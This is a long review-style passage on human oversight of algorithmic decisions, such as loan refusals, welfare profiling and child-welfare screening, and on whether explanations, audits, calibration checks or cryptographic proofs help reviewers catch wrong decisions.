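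People who oversee automated systems sometimes trust them too much. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Others disagree with the system but make decisions worse. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher towards black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

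Green also finds a contradiction in what courts ask of reviewers. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

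His review is strongest as evidence against assuming that oversight works by default. It is weaker evidence that oversight must fail, because the studies cover very different tasks and he accepts that better design may help somewhat. He doubts it will help much, because organisations usually adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

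### The Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the software calculated each person's profile from 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. The third group, about 30% of the unemployed, included people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered this group little help.

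Clerks had the final say and could reject the computer's result. Early figures suggest they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

Such a low rate limits how many errors the clerks could have corrected, although it does not necessarily mean that they failed. They changed fewer than 100 of every 10,000 results, so if 500 were wrong, they corrected fewer than a fifth of them. Their reasons for not intervening are stronger evidence against the oversight, because lack of time and fear of a supervisor do not depend on whether the computer was right.

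AlgorithmWatch also found that practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's result was effectively final, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a mixed-methods study of the same system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all influence how frontline staff oversee software. The option to reject a result can therefore give staff real control in some offices but not in others.

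The important changes came from outside the job centres. Panoptykon, a digital rights group, used freedom of information law to obtain the interview questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group, a pattern that a clerk could hardly have discovered from individual interviews. The human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that the law authorising the system should itself have specified what data the system used. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

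### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, as a test of how they would treat a lender. The researchers trained models to predict the results. A "generic" AI, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while a "fair" AI used neither input.

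In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic AI. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect the applicants. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without any AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

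However, participants rejected much of the AI's advice, without distinguishing good advice from bad. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one.

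Pay may explain part of the result. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether fair or generic. Those with the generic AI had to give up expected income to avoid discriminating. This was a hard test of fairness, but a realistic one, because loan officers also have commercial targets. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had the power to choose differently and knew about the bias, but their intentions did not fit the task of preventing discrimination.

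The participants chose between strangers for small sums, so the effects may not be the same size in real banks. There is little field evidence to compare these results with. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, note that evaluations comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions are still scarce.

### Child-welfare workers who corrected a faulty score

One of the best cases for human discretion comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its staff decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool flagged the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

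The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and examined what staff had done with them. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their judgement, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores in this range, compared with 15% of the rest.

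Staff did take the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones, and the share of investigations that led to services rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why discretion helped. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they often had the correct information when the tool did not, and they had time to use it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is uncertain whether staff who started later would do as well. The Polish clerks had the same formal power to disagree but less time.

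The success has limits, because most of the scoring errors were small and the study identified wrong scores by comparing them with what the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. Staff also dismissed 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, so they recognised mistaken flags only somewhat better than chance. That difference would fall far short of the ratio of 19, although the comparison is loose because a worker can have good reasons not to investigate a family with a correct high score.

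### Blaming the reviewer

Green's second objection to oversight policies is that they protect the people who chose the system. Managers can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the employee when it doesn't. In his main example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the software blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

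Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had the power to affect it, enough knowledge, and control over her own actions. These are also the first three of their conditions for effective oversight, so the conditions can help divide the blame for a wrong decision. On this view, a bank cannot hold a clerk responsible for a wrong refusal if it gave him two minutes and a screen that showed only the score. Whoever designed his job is responsible. If the clerk had the full file, enough time and real authority, and ignored an obvious mistake, he shares the responsibility.

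People in the reviewer's position seem to judge themselves similarly. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. The paper recommends that designers give overseers a real choice and the ability to prevent harm. A bank that gives its clerk only a formal role may thus end up with someone who can't prevent errors and doesn't see them as his concern.

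### Improving the reviewer's job

Workload is the easiest thing to change. A bank clerk who spends two minutes on each of 10,000 files could instead spend twenty minutes on each of the 1,000 closest to the cut-off, where a review is more likely to help. The bank would still need to review a sample of the other 9,000, because a model can give an unusual applicant a score that is far from the cut-off but wrong.

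Training helps more with some problems than others. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting them later. Green argues that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. The Allegheny workers' experience suggests teaching new reviewers to decide cases without scores before they start using them. A bank can apply the same idea to daily work by having the clerk record a provisional view before seeing the model's answer. Green considers this promising, as do Sterz and colleagues, although people tend to like such systems less.

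A reviewer who has the authority to overrule the model also needs protection from the consequences of doing so. If a clerk must write a report whenever he overrules the model, but not when he agrees with it, agreeing is the safer choice even when he knows the model is wrong. The bank could ask for reasons in both cases, or in a random sample of each. It could also exempt the reviewer from lending targets, which would reduce the conflict that the Italian and German professionals faced. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on workshops with prospective users, adds that the work should be stimulating and leave room for autonomy, since a bored reviewer soon stops paying attention.

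None of these changes guarantees that a review does more good than harm, so several researchers want organisations to test their reviews. Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both the final decisions and the overrides for bias. Participants in their study also wanted feedback, because they never learned whether their choices had been right. Such feedback is particularly hard for lenders to provide, since they do not find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

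Green would go further and move the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before a public agency used an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and produce evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Having a reviewer would not be enough to permit an algorithm that was too unreliable to use alone.

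This approach would have suited the Polish system, whose main faults were in the scoring rules. It is harder to apply to a bank, which does not answer to voters, though a data protection authority could demand the same evidence as part of an impact assessment. But even a well-tested model will sometimes be given wrong data, such as another customer's missed payment, and the refused applicant still needs a clerk with the time to find the error and the authority to correct it.

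## Whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong decisions

Suppose the bank gives its clerk enough time and real authority, and adds an explanation of the model's score to his screen. The explanation can improve his oversight by helping him reverse more wrong decisions or fewer right ones. If he reverses more of both, even a small rise in the share of right decisions he reverses can cancel the gain, because most of the model's decisions are right. A good study therefore reports separately what reviewers do when the model is wrong and when it is right.

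Many studies measure people's attitudes rather than whether they catch wrong decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts about AI decisions. The explanations raised participants' sense of understanding for all seven types of chart, and their trust in six of the seven scenarios. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Neither result shows that anyone noticed a mistake, and trusting a wrong score more makes a clerk worse at reviewing it.

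Explanations can raise reviewers' accuracy without helping them catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI is better at the task than the people it advises, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they have stopped checking. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this weakness in earlier research that seemed to favour explanations. In one of those experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

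A fair test also needs a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. Otherwise, researchers could easily credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer itself. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group and found that the AI's predictions generally improved decisions, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive.

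### Small effects on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of this research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

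Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people working alone classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. This would support Green's doubts about asking staff to check a model that predicts better than they do.

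The null result for explanations covers very different tasks and methods, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. A later meta-analysis specifically on explanations, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people do only slightly better with explanations than with the AI's answer alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still.

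Evidence on generative AI is slightly more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The overall pattern was the same as in 2024, but this time people gained more from AI that explained its answers. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The gain was also relative to people working without AI, so explanations could produce it simply by making people follow a strong system more often.

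Several experiments that separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones suggest that explanations help in some cases and do harm in others. A small average effect therefore may not mean that explanations make little difference to anyone.

### Good arguments for wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so copying it would bring no advantage. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

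On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time, or 88% when people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people found the AI's mistakes there obvious.

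People seem to have treated the explanations as reasons to accept the AI's answer. For example, someone who sees three enthusiastic phrases highlighted in a beer review may call it positive without noticing that the last sentence is damning. Explanations written by a human expert brought no significant improvement over the AI's own. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they also had to know the right answer to correct a mistake, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

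Language models can produce much more fluent arguments. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people an AI's prediction alone with showing it alongside different explanations written by a language model. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, but their accuracy hardly changed, and much of the added reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong.

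In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after reading its explanation. By the last stage they had also become more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by always accepting its answer. The test statistics suggest that there were only about 27 participants, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger studies.

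These results are discouraging for a bank that uses a language model to write reasons for its refusals. The clerk would read an equally well-written case for refusing the applicant whether the refusal was right or wrong.

### Too much to look at

Explanations can also distract people from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, but only some saw the formula and the weight of each input.

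The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, which worked well for ordinary apartments. Participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, for which the predicted price was far too high. Those who could see the formula corrected the error less than those who could not. The result held in a second experiment, which used lower prices in case New York prices had confused people.

Participants who saw a version of the formula with only two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but this understanding did not help them notice when it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted participants from the unusual number of bathrooms. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

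A bank could do the same at little cost. If an applicant has high savings and no credit record, the clerk's screen could show that few past customers had this combination. This may help the clerk more than a list of weights, because it gives him a reason to be careful with this score, which an account of how the model treats typical customers does not.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this kind of remedy directly. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate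 content and flavour, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. A further group worked without AI.

| Participants who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | AI with explanation shown at once | AI after a delay, a first decision or a click |
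|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of those without AI did. People who had to think first did better than those who saw the suggestion immediately, but still worse than those without AI. Overall accuracy with AI was almost the same whether or not people had to think first, which implies that the extra thinking also led them to reject some good suggestions.

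The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed to participants' errors. It does show that displaying an explanation doesn't guarantee that people will catch a wrong answer. The results give another reason to distrust satisfaction surveys, because participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Participants also rated the designs that helped them catch mistakes as more complex.

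### When checking is easy

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely on AI, meaning they agree with it when it is wrong, partly because checking its answers takes more effort than seems worthwhile. On this view, overreliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

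In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI recommended an exit, and was right 80% of the time. It explained its choice by highlighting a path to that exit, which went through a wall when the recommendation was wrong. The highlighting made no difference in small and medium-sized mazes. In the largest ones, which people found hard to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

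The form of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions (left, up, right and so on), people followed wrong answers as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. In another study, a bonus of 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct maze reduced overreliance.

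Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a path drawn through a maze is easy to check even if the maze is hard to solve, and a trivia answer is easy to check if it comes with a passage from a reliable source. Highlighting the words that influenced a model's answer does not let people check whether the answer is correct.

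Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but performed about as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern needs confirmation from new experiments.

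They also think it matters little to a reviewer whether an explanation is faithful to the model. This is consistent with the apartment experiments, where seeing the actual formula did not help participants. Faithfulness still matters to an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again.

### Experiments with professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public working online for a few dollars. Professionals might use explanations better because they know more and have more at stake. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged real online purchases whose outcomes were known. Some screens showed only the model's fraud score, and others added explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third common method. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

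Chen and Talwalkar also describe a study on matching academic papers with suitable reviewers. The researchers designed a simpler task for people outside the field, who had to find the article that matched a summary. Most participants who saw standard explanations thought the highlighted text was helpful, but as a group they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP did not highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

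Highlighting similar passages in the two documents, without explaining the model, worked better than either the standard explanations or the scores alone, because it directed people to evidence they could compare for themselves.

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of electronic products for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from the AI, and half also saw a heatmap marking the areas that had influenced it. The last column in the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without a defect or lesion.

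| | Wrong AI outputs overruled | Right AI outputs overruled | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 88.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 96.3% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 79.1% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 83.8% |

The heatmaps helped the factory workers catch more of the AI's mistakes and reject fewer of its correct answers. They also made the radiologists more accurate, but only because the radiologists overruled fewer correct answers. The radiologists caught slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, so a hospital that relied on its radiologists mainly to find those mistakes would have gained nothing from the heatmaps.

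The AI alone scored 95.6% in the factory and 82.2% on the X-rays. Both groups did worse than the AI alone when they saw only a score, and slightly better when they saw heatmaps. This is one of the few cases in which reviewers reduced accuracy without an explanation and improved it with one.

The heatmap is easier to check in the factory task than in the radiology task. A factory worker can compare the marked spot with an on-screen picture of a faultless product, and the whole inspection took about five seconds. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs, and a faint shadow in the marked area may or may not be a lesion.

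Other medical studies are harder to interpret. In the review of medical imaging, 23 of 34 studies reported that diagnoses improved and four found no significant change. But many of them compared clinicians' performance before and after they received help from the AI, so much of the gain may come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

Explanations may also help professionals decide which cases to delegate to an AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes an experiment in which domain experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who were first given an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own abilities more accurately and delegated more effectively. This is useful when an organisation divides cases between people and software, but it doesn't show that the experts would catch a mistake in a case they were asked to review.

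### What a loan clerk can check

A loan refusal can be wrong because the data are wrong or because the prediction is wrong. The clerk can check the data, for example by comparing a recorded missed payment with the applicant's bank statements. If the data are correct but the model overestimates her risk of default, he can't discover this from the file, because nobody yet knows whether she would repay. Feature attribution describes why the model predicts default, but it gives him no independent way to test that prediction. Fok and Weld list an earlier lending experiment in which such explanations did not make people and the model perform better together than either did alone.

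Explanations should therefore be most useful for finding wrong data, especially if the model has many inputs. A clerk with twenty minutes can't verify a hundred entries, but he may be able to verify the five that lowered the score most. The bank would help him further by linking each one to its source document. None of the experiments above tested this kind of check on a loan file, so this is a reasonable inference from the maze and factory experiments.

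Checking for discrimination is harder because an explanation can look proper even when the decision is discriminatory. In a study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), participants used an AI to guess people's occupations from short biographies. The explanations, which highlighted words in the biographies, did not help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode more recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously connected with gender, but tended to accept wrong recommendations that matched stereotypes when the words seemed relevant to the job.

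A clerk would probably object to an explanation that mentioned nationality, but is much less likely to object to one that mentioned "years at current address", even if that factor puts foreign nationals at a disadvantage.

### What the experiments leave open

Few of these tasks resemble a day's work in a bank. Participants typically spent 15 or 20 minutes on them, and some received immediate feedback on their answers, which lenders can't give reviewers about applicants they refused. Researchers also need questions with known answers so they can count mistakes. This excludes much of what a human reviewer is supposed to consider, such as whether a spell in hospital excuses a missed payment.

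The AI in the maze and meal experiments was wrong in a fifth or a quarter of cases, so participants had plenty of mistakes to find. If a model is wrong in only 5% of cases, a clerk may stop looking for errors. But the effect of the bonuses in the maze study suggests that the clerk would check more carefully if rewarded by an employer for finding them. The experiments do not show which effect would be stronger over months of routine work.

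They also gave the explanations to people who were judging someone or something else. The refused applicant has a strong reason to check what the bank tells her about her own case, and she may know at once that she never missed a payment, whereas the clerk would have to search for the proof. If the effort of checking matters as much as Vasconcelos and colleagues believe, an explanation could help her more than it helps him. To find out, researchers would have to give explanations to people who had received wrong decisions, let them contest those decisions before a reviewer, and count how many the reviewer corrected.

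## Whether oversight can work without explanations

In most of the experiments, reviewers saw only the case, the AI's answer and sometimes an explanation. A bank clerk reviewing a loan decision can also open the applicant's bank statements or phone her, and the bank's managers can look up how thousands of earlier loans turned out. The modest results for explanations matter less if such checks work, but they are a serious problem if nobody can oversee a model without explaining it.

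### The argument that oversight needs explanations

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective oversight requires telling wrong decisions from right ones.
2. Telling them apart requires knowing why the system decided as it did.
3. Effective oversight therefore requires an explanation.

The first premise is plausible for individual review. A clerk who can't tell wrong decisions from right ones will add more errors than he removes if the model is usually right. But a manager who oversees the whole system can learn that the model makes too many mistakes about some group without knowing which refusals were mistakes, much as a factory can reject a batch of light bulbs after testing fifty of them.

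The second premise is easier to attack, because people often check results without knowing how they were produced. Anyone can check a calculator's multiplication by redoing it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on Australian public law, gives the example of a driver filmed running a red light. The video is enough to justify the ticket, and demanding a full explanation would be unreasonable. Someone who loses a lottery needs to know that nobody rigged the draw, but not why her number didn't come up.

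A defender of explanations can reply that a loan refusal leaves no record, such as a video, that would show whether it was correct. Once the bank refuses an applicant, nobody can observe whether she would have repaid, so a reviewer can judge only the grounds for the refusal. Some decisions are also wrong because of their grounds, whatever the result. A bank that refuses an applicant because of her religion wrongs her even if her income was too low for the loan anyway.

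The reply shows that grounds sometimes matter, but not that the bank can produce an explanation that reveals them. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, object that software that explains a complex model's decisions afterwards often fails to identify the actual reasons for them. They prefer interpretable models, which people can read directly, such as short decision trees, and they accept that these are sometimes less accurate. If they are right, the bank could not satisfy the necessity argument by adding a chart to the clerk's screen and might have to give up its complex model, which is more than many of the argument's supporters want.

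### Four wrong refusals

Whether other checks can replace an explanation depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a bank's model refuses four applicants:

- One has a false record, because her file contains a missed payment that belongs to another customer.
- One is a foreign national. The model counts years at the current address, which lowers foreign nationals' scores by more than their record of repayment warrants.
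- One is unlike anyone in the training data. She has just returned from ten years abroad, with high savings and no credit record, and would easily repay the loan.
- One loses points because her parents once defaulted on a loan. The record is correct, the bank applies the rule to everyone, and people with such parents do default slightly more often. But the rule makes her answer for debts that she never took on.

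### Deciding the case afresh

The simplest substitute for an explanation is to have a person decide without seeing the model's output. A bank can hide the model's score from the clerk and give him the application, its supporting documents and a chance to hear from the applicant. The clerk applies the bank's written lending policy and reaches his own decision. Nobody compares it with the model's until he has finished.

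This works well for the false record, as long as the clerk checks the bank statements and not just the incorrect database entry the model used. It also works for the applicant from abroad, because the clerk can ask where she has been and accept a foreign credit report, which the model could not use.

The reviewer will probably miss the bias against foreign nationals. He may give this applicant a loan, but he sees only one file and has no reason to suspect a pattern. He may also have prejudices of his own. He will ignore the rule about parents if the lending policy doesn't contain it. The applicant then gets her loan, but the model keeps deducting points from everyone else in her position.

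A fresh decision also doesn't show whether the clerk or the model is right when they disagree. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases, the clerk working alone is wrong in 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they disagree 140 times, and the model is right in 95 of those. If the bank always followed the clerk, it would make 100 errors, compared with 50 if it always followed the model. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* warns that human review tends to add mistakes even when the algorithm is simple.

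The bank should therefore review the case when the clerk disagrees with the model, and reverse the model's decision if he can identify something it got wrong or did not have, such as a misfiled payment or a foreign credit report. He can do this without an explanation of the score. If he only thinks the applicant looks reliable, the model is more likely to be right.

### Comparing groups

An auditor can test for bias without seeing how the model works. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a year, and the bank approves 63% of the 8,000 citizens and 48% of the 2,000 foreign nationals. The auditor would proceed in three steps:

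1. She compares the approval rates and finds a gap of 15 percentage points.
2. She compares only applicants with similar incomes, debts and payment records. The gap falls to 9 points, so differences in finances account for part of it.
3. She reruns the foreign nationals' applications with as many years at an address as citizens typically have. The gap among similar applicants falls to 1 point.

The last step identifies the input responsible for most of the remaining gap. This explains the model's treatment of a group, though not why any individual was refused. An audit that goes beyond counting approvals therefore still involves explanation, but the auditor produces it by experiment and doesn't have to rely on the bank's account.

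Kroll, Huey and colleagues are cautious about this approach in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They point out that computer scientists regard testing a system only from the outside as the least powerful way to understand it, because the tester may not know what caused a difference or whether it matters. An auditor who can see the design can test the parts separately. But like Edwards and Veale, they note that people who examine only their own decisions cannot detect discrimination.

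Group comparisons miss the false record because averaging hides it. They are also little use for the applicant from abroad, because there are too few people like her. If the bank approves 60% of applicants overall but only four of the 12 like her, chance alone would produce a result at least that low about 6% of the time, so an auditor could reasonably suspect a problem but could not prove one.

The auditor would see the effect of the rule about parents in the comparison only if she thought to sort applicants by their parents' debts. Even then, she could not tell from the figures whether the bank is allowed to hold those debts against the applicants.

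### Comparing predictions with what happened

A bank can also record each applicant's estimated risk, follow the loans for a year or two and count the defaults. If the estimates are accurate, about 8 in 100 borrowers with an estimated risk of 8% will default. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its estimates match the results in this way, and a bank can check calibration separately for each group.

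But the bank learns only whether the people it lent money to repay. To find out about the others, it would have to approve some applicants whom the model rejects. Suppose it picks 200 of the year's 4,000 refused applicants at random and lends to them. If their average estimated risk is 20%, about 40 should default. If only 24 do, the model almost certainly overestimates the risk of lending to the people it refuses. With a larger sample, the bank could see whether the model overestimates risk more for foreign nationals.

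The experiment leaves the bank with 24 bad loans and may put some borrowers into debt they can't repay, but it is the only one of these checks that directly measures whether the refusals were mistaken. It would also show when a model has become outdated, for example after a recession.

Testing the accuracy of predictions does little for anyone refused in the meantime. A few false records hardly affect the averages, and the applicant from abroad belongs to a group too small to measure. The rule about parents easily passes the test because it makes the predictions more accurate.

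### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

All these checks assume that the auditor tests the same model the bank uses. A dishonest bank could show her a clean version, or replace its model after a complaint. Kroll and colleagues cite voting machines in the United States, where officials in many places replaced certified software with uncertified updates.

"Accountable Algorithms" proposes procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker applies an announced set of rules consistently in every case. A bank, for example, must fix its rule before it knows the applicants, use the same rule for each of them, and be able to reproduce every decision from the rule and the data. If the process involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random numbers. The bank can prove all this while keeping the rule secret.

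Kroll and colleagues use two cryptographic tools. The first, a cryptographic commitment, works like a sealed envelope. A computer calculates a key and a short code from a file, and the code reveals nothing about the file's contents. Anyone later given the file and the key can check that the file is the original, and nobody can find a different file that passes the check. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their textbook example is two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

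For a loan, the procedure would work like this:

1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its model.
2. When someone applies, it makes one commitment to her data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. The applicant, or anyone else, checks the proof and sees that it refers to the same model as everyone else's.
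5. If she goes to court, the judge can order the bank to open the envelopes.

The third step matters because a commitment alone could contain nonsense, and nobody would know until the bank had to open it.

Kroll and colleagues apply the method to the US immigrant visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government of favouritism, and the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year at first reported wrong results, partly because of programming errors. The method fits this case because the law sets the rules and the main worry is whether officials followed them.

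The proof would expose a penalty that a bank employee had secretly added for one customer. It would not help with the false record, because it shows only that the model correctly processed the data it received. The applicant from abroad and the one with defaulting parents would also receive valid proofs. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy.

They suggest proving further properties, for instance that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A similar proof for nationality would not expose the bias against foreign nationals here, because the model doesn't use nationality as an input and reversing it changes nothing. The bank would have to prove a property of the results across groups.

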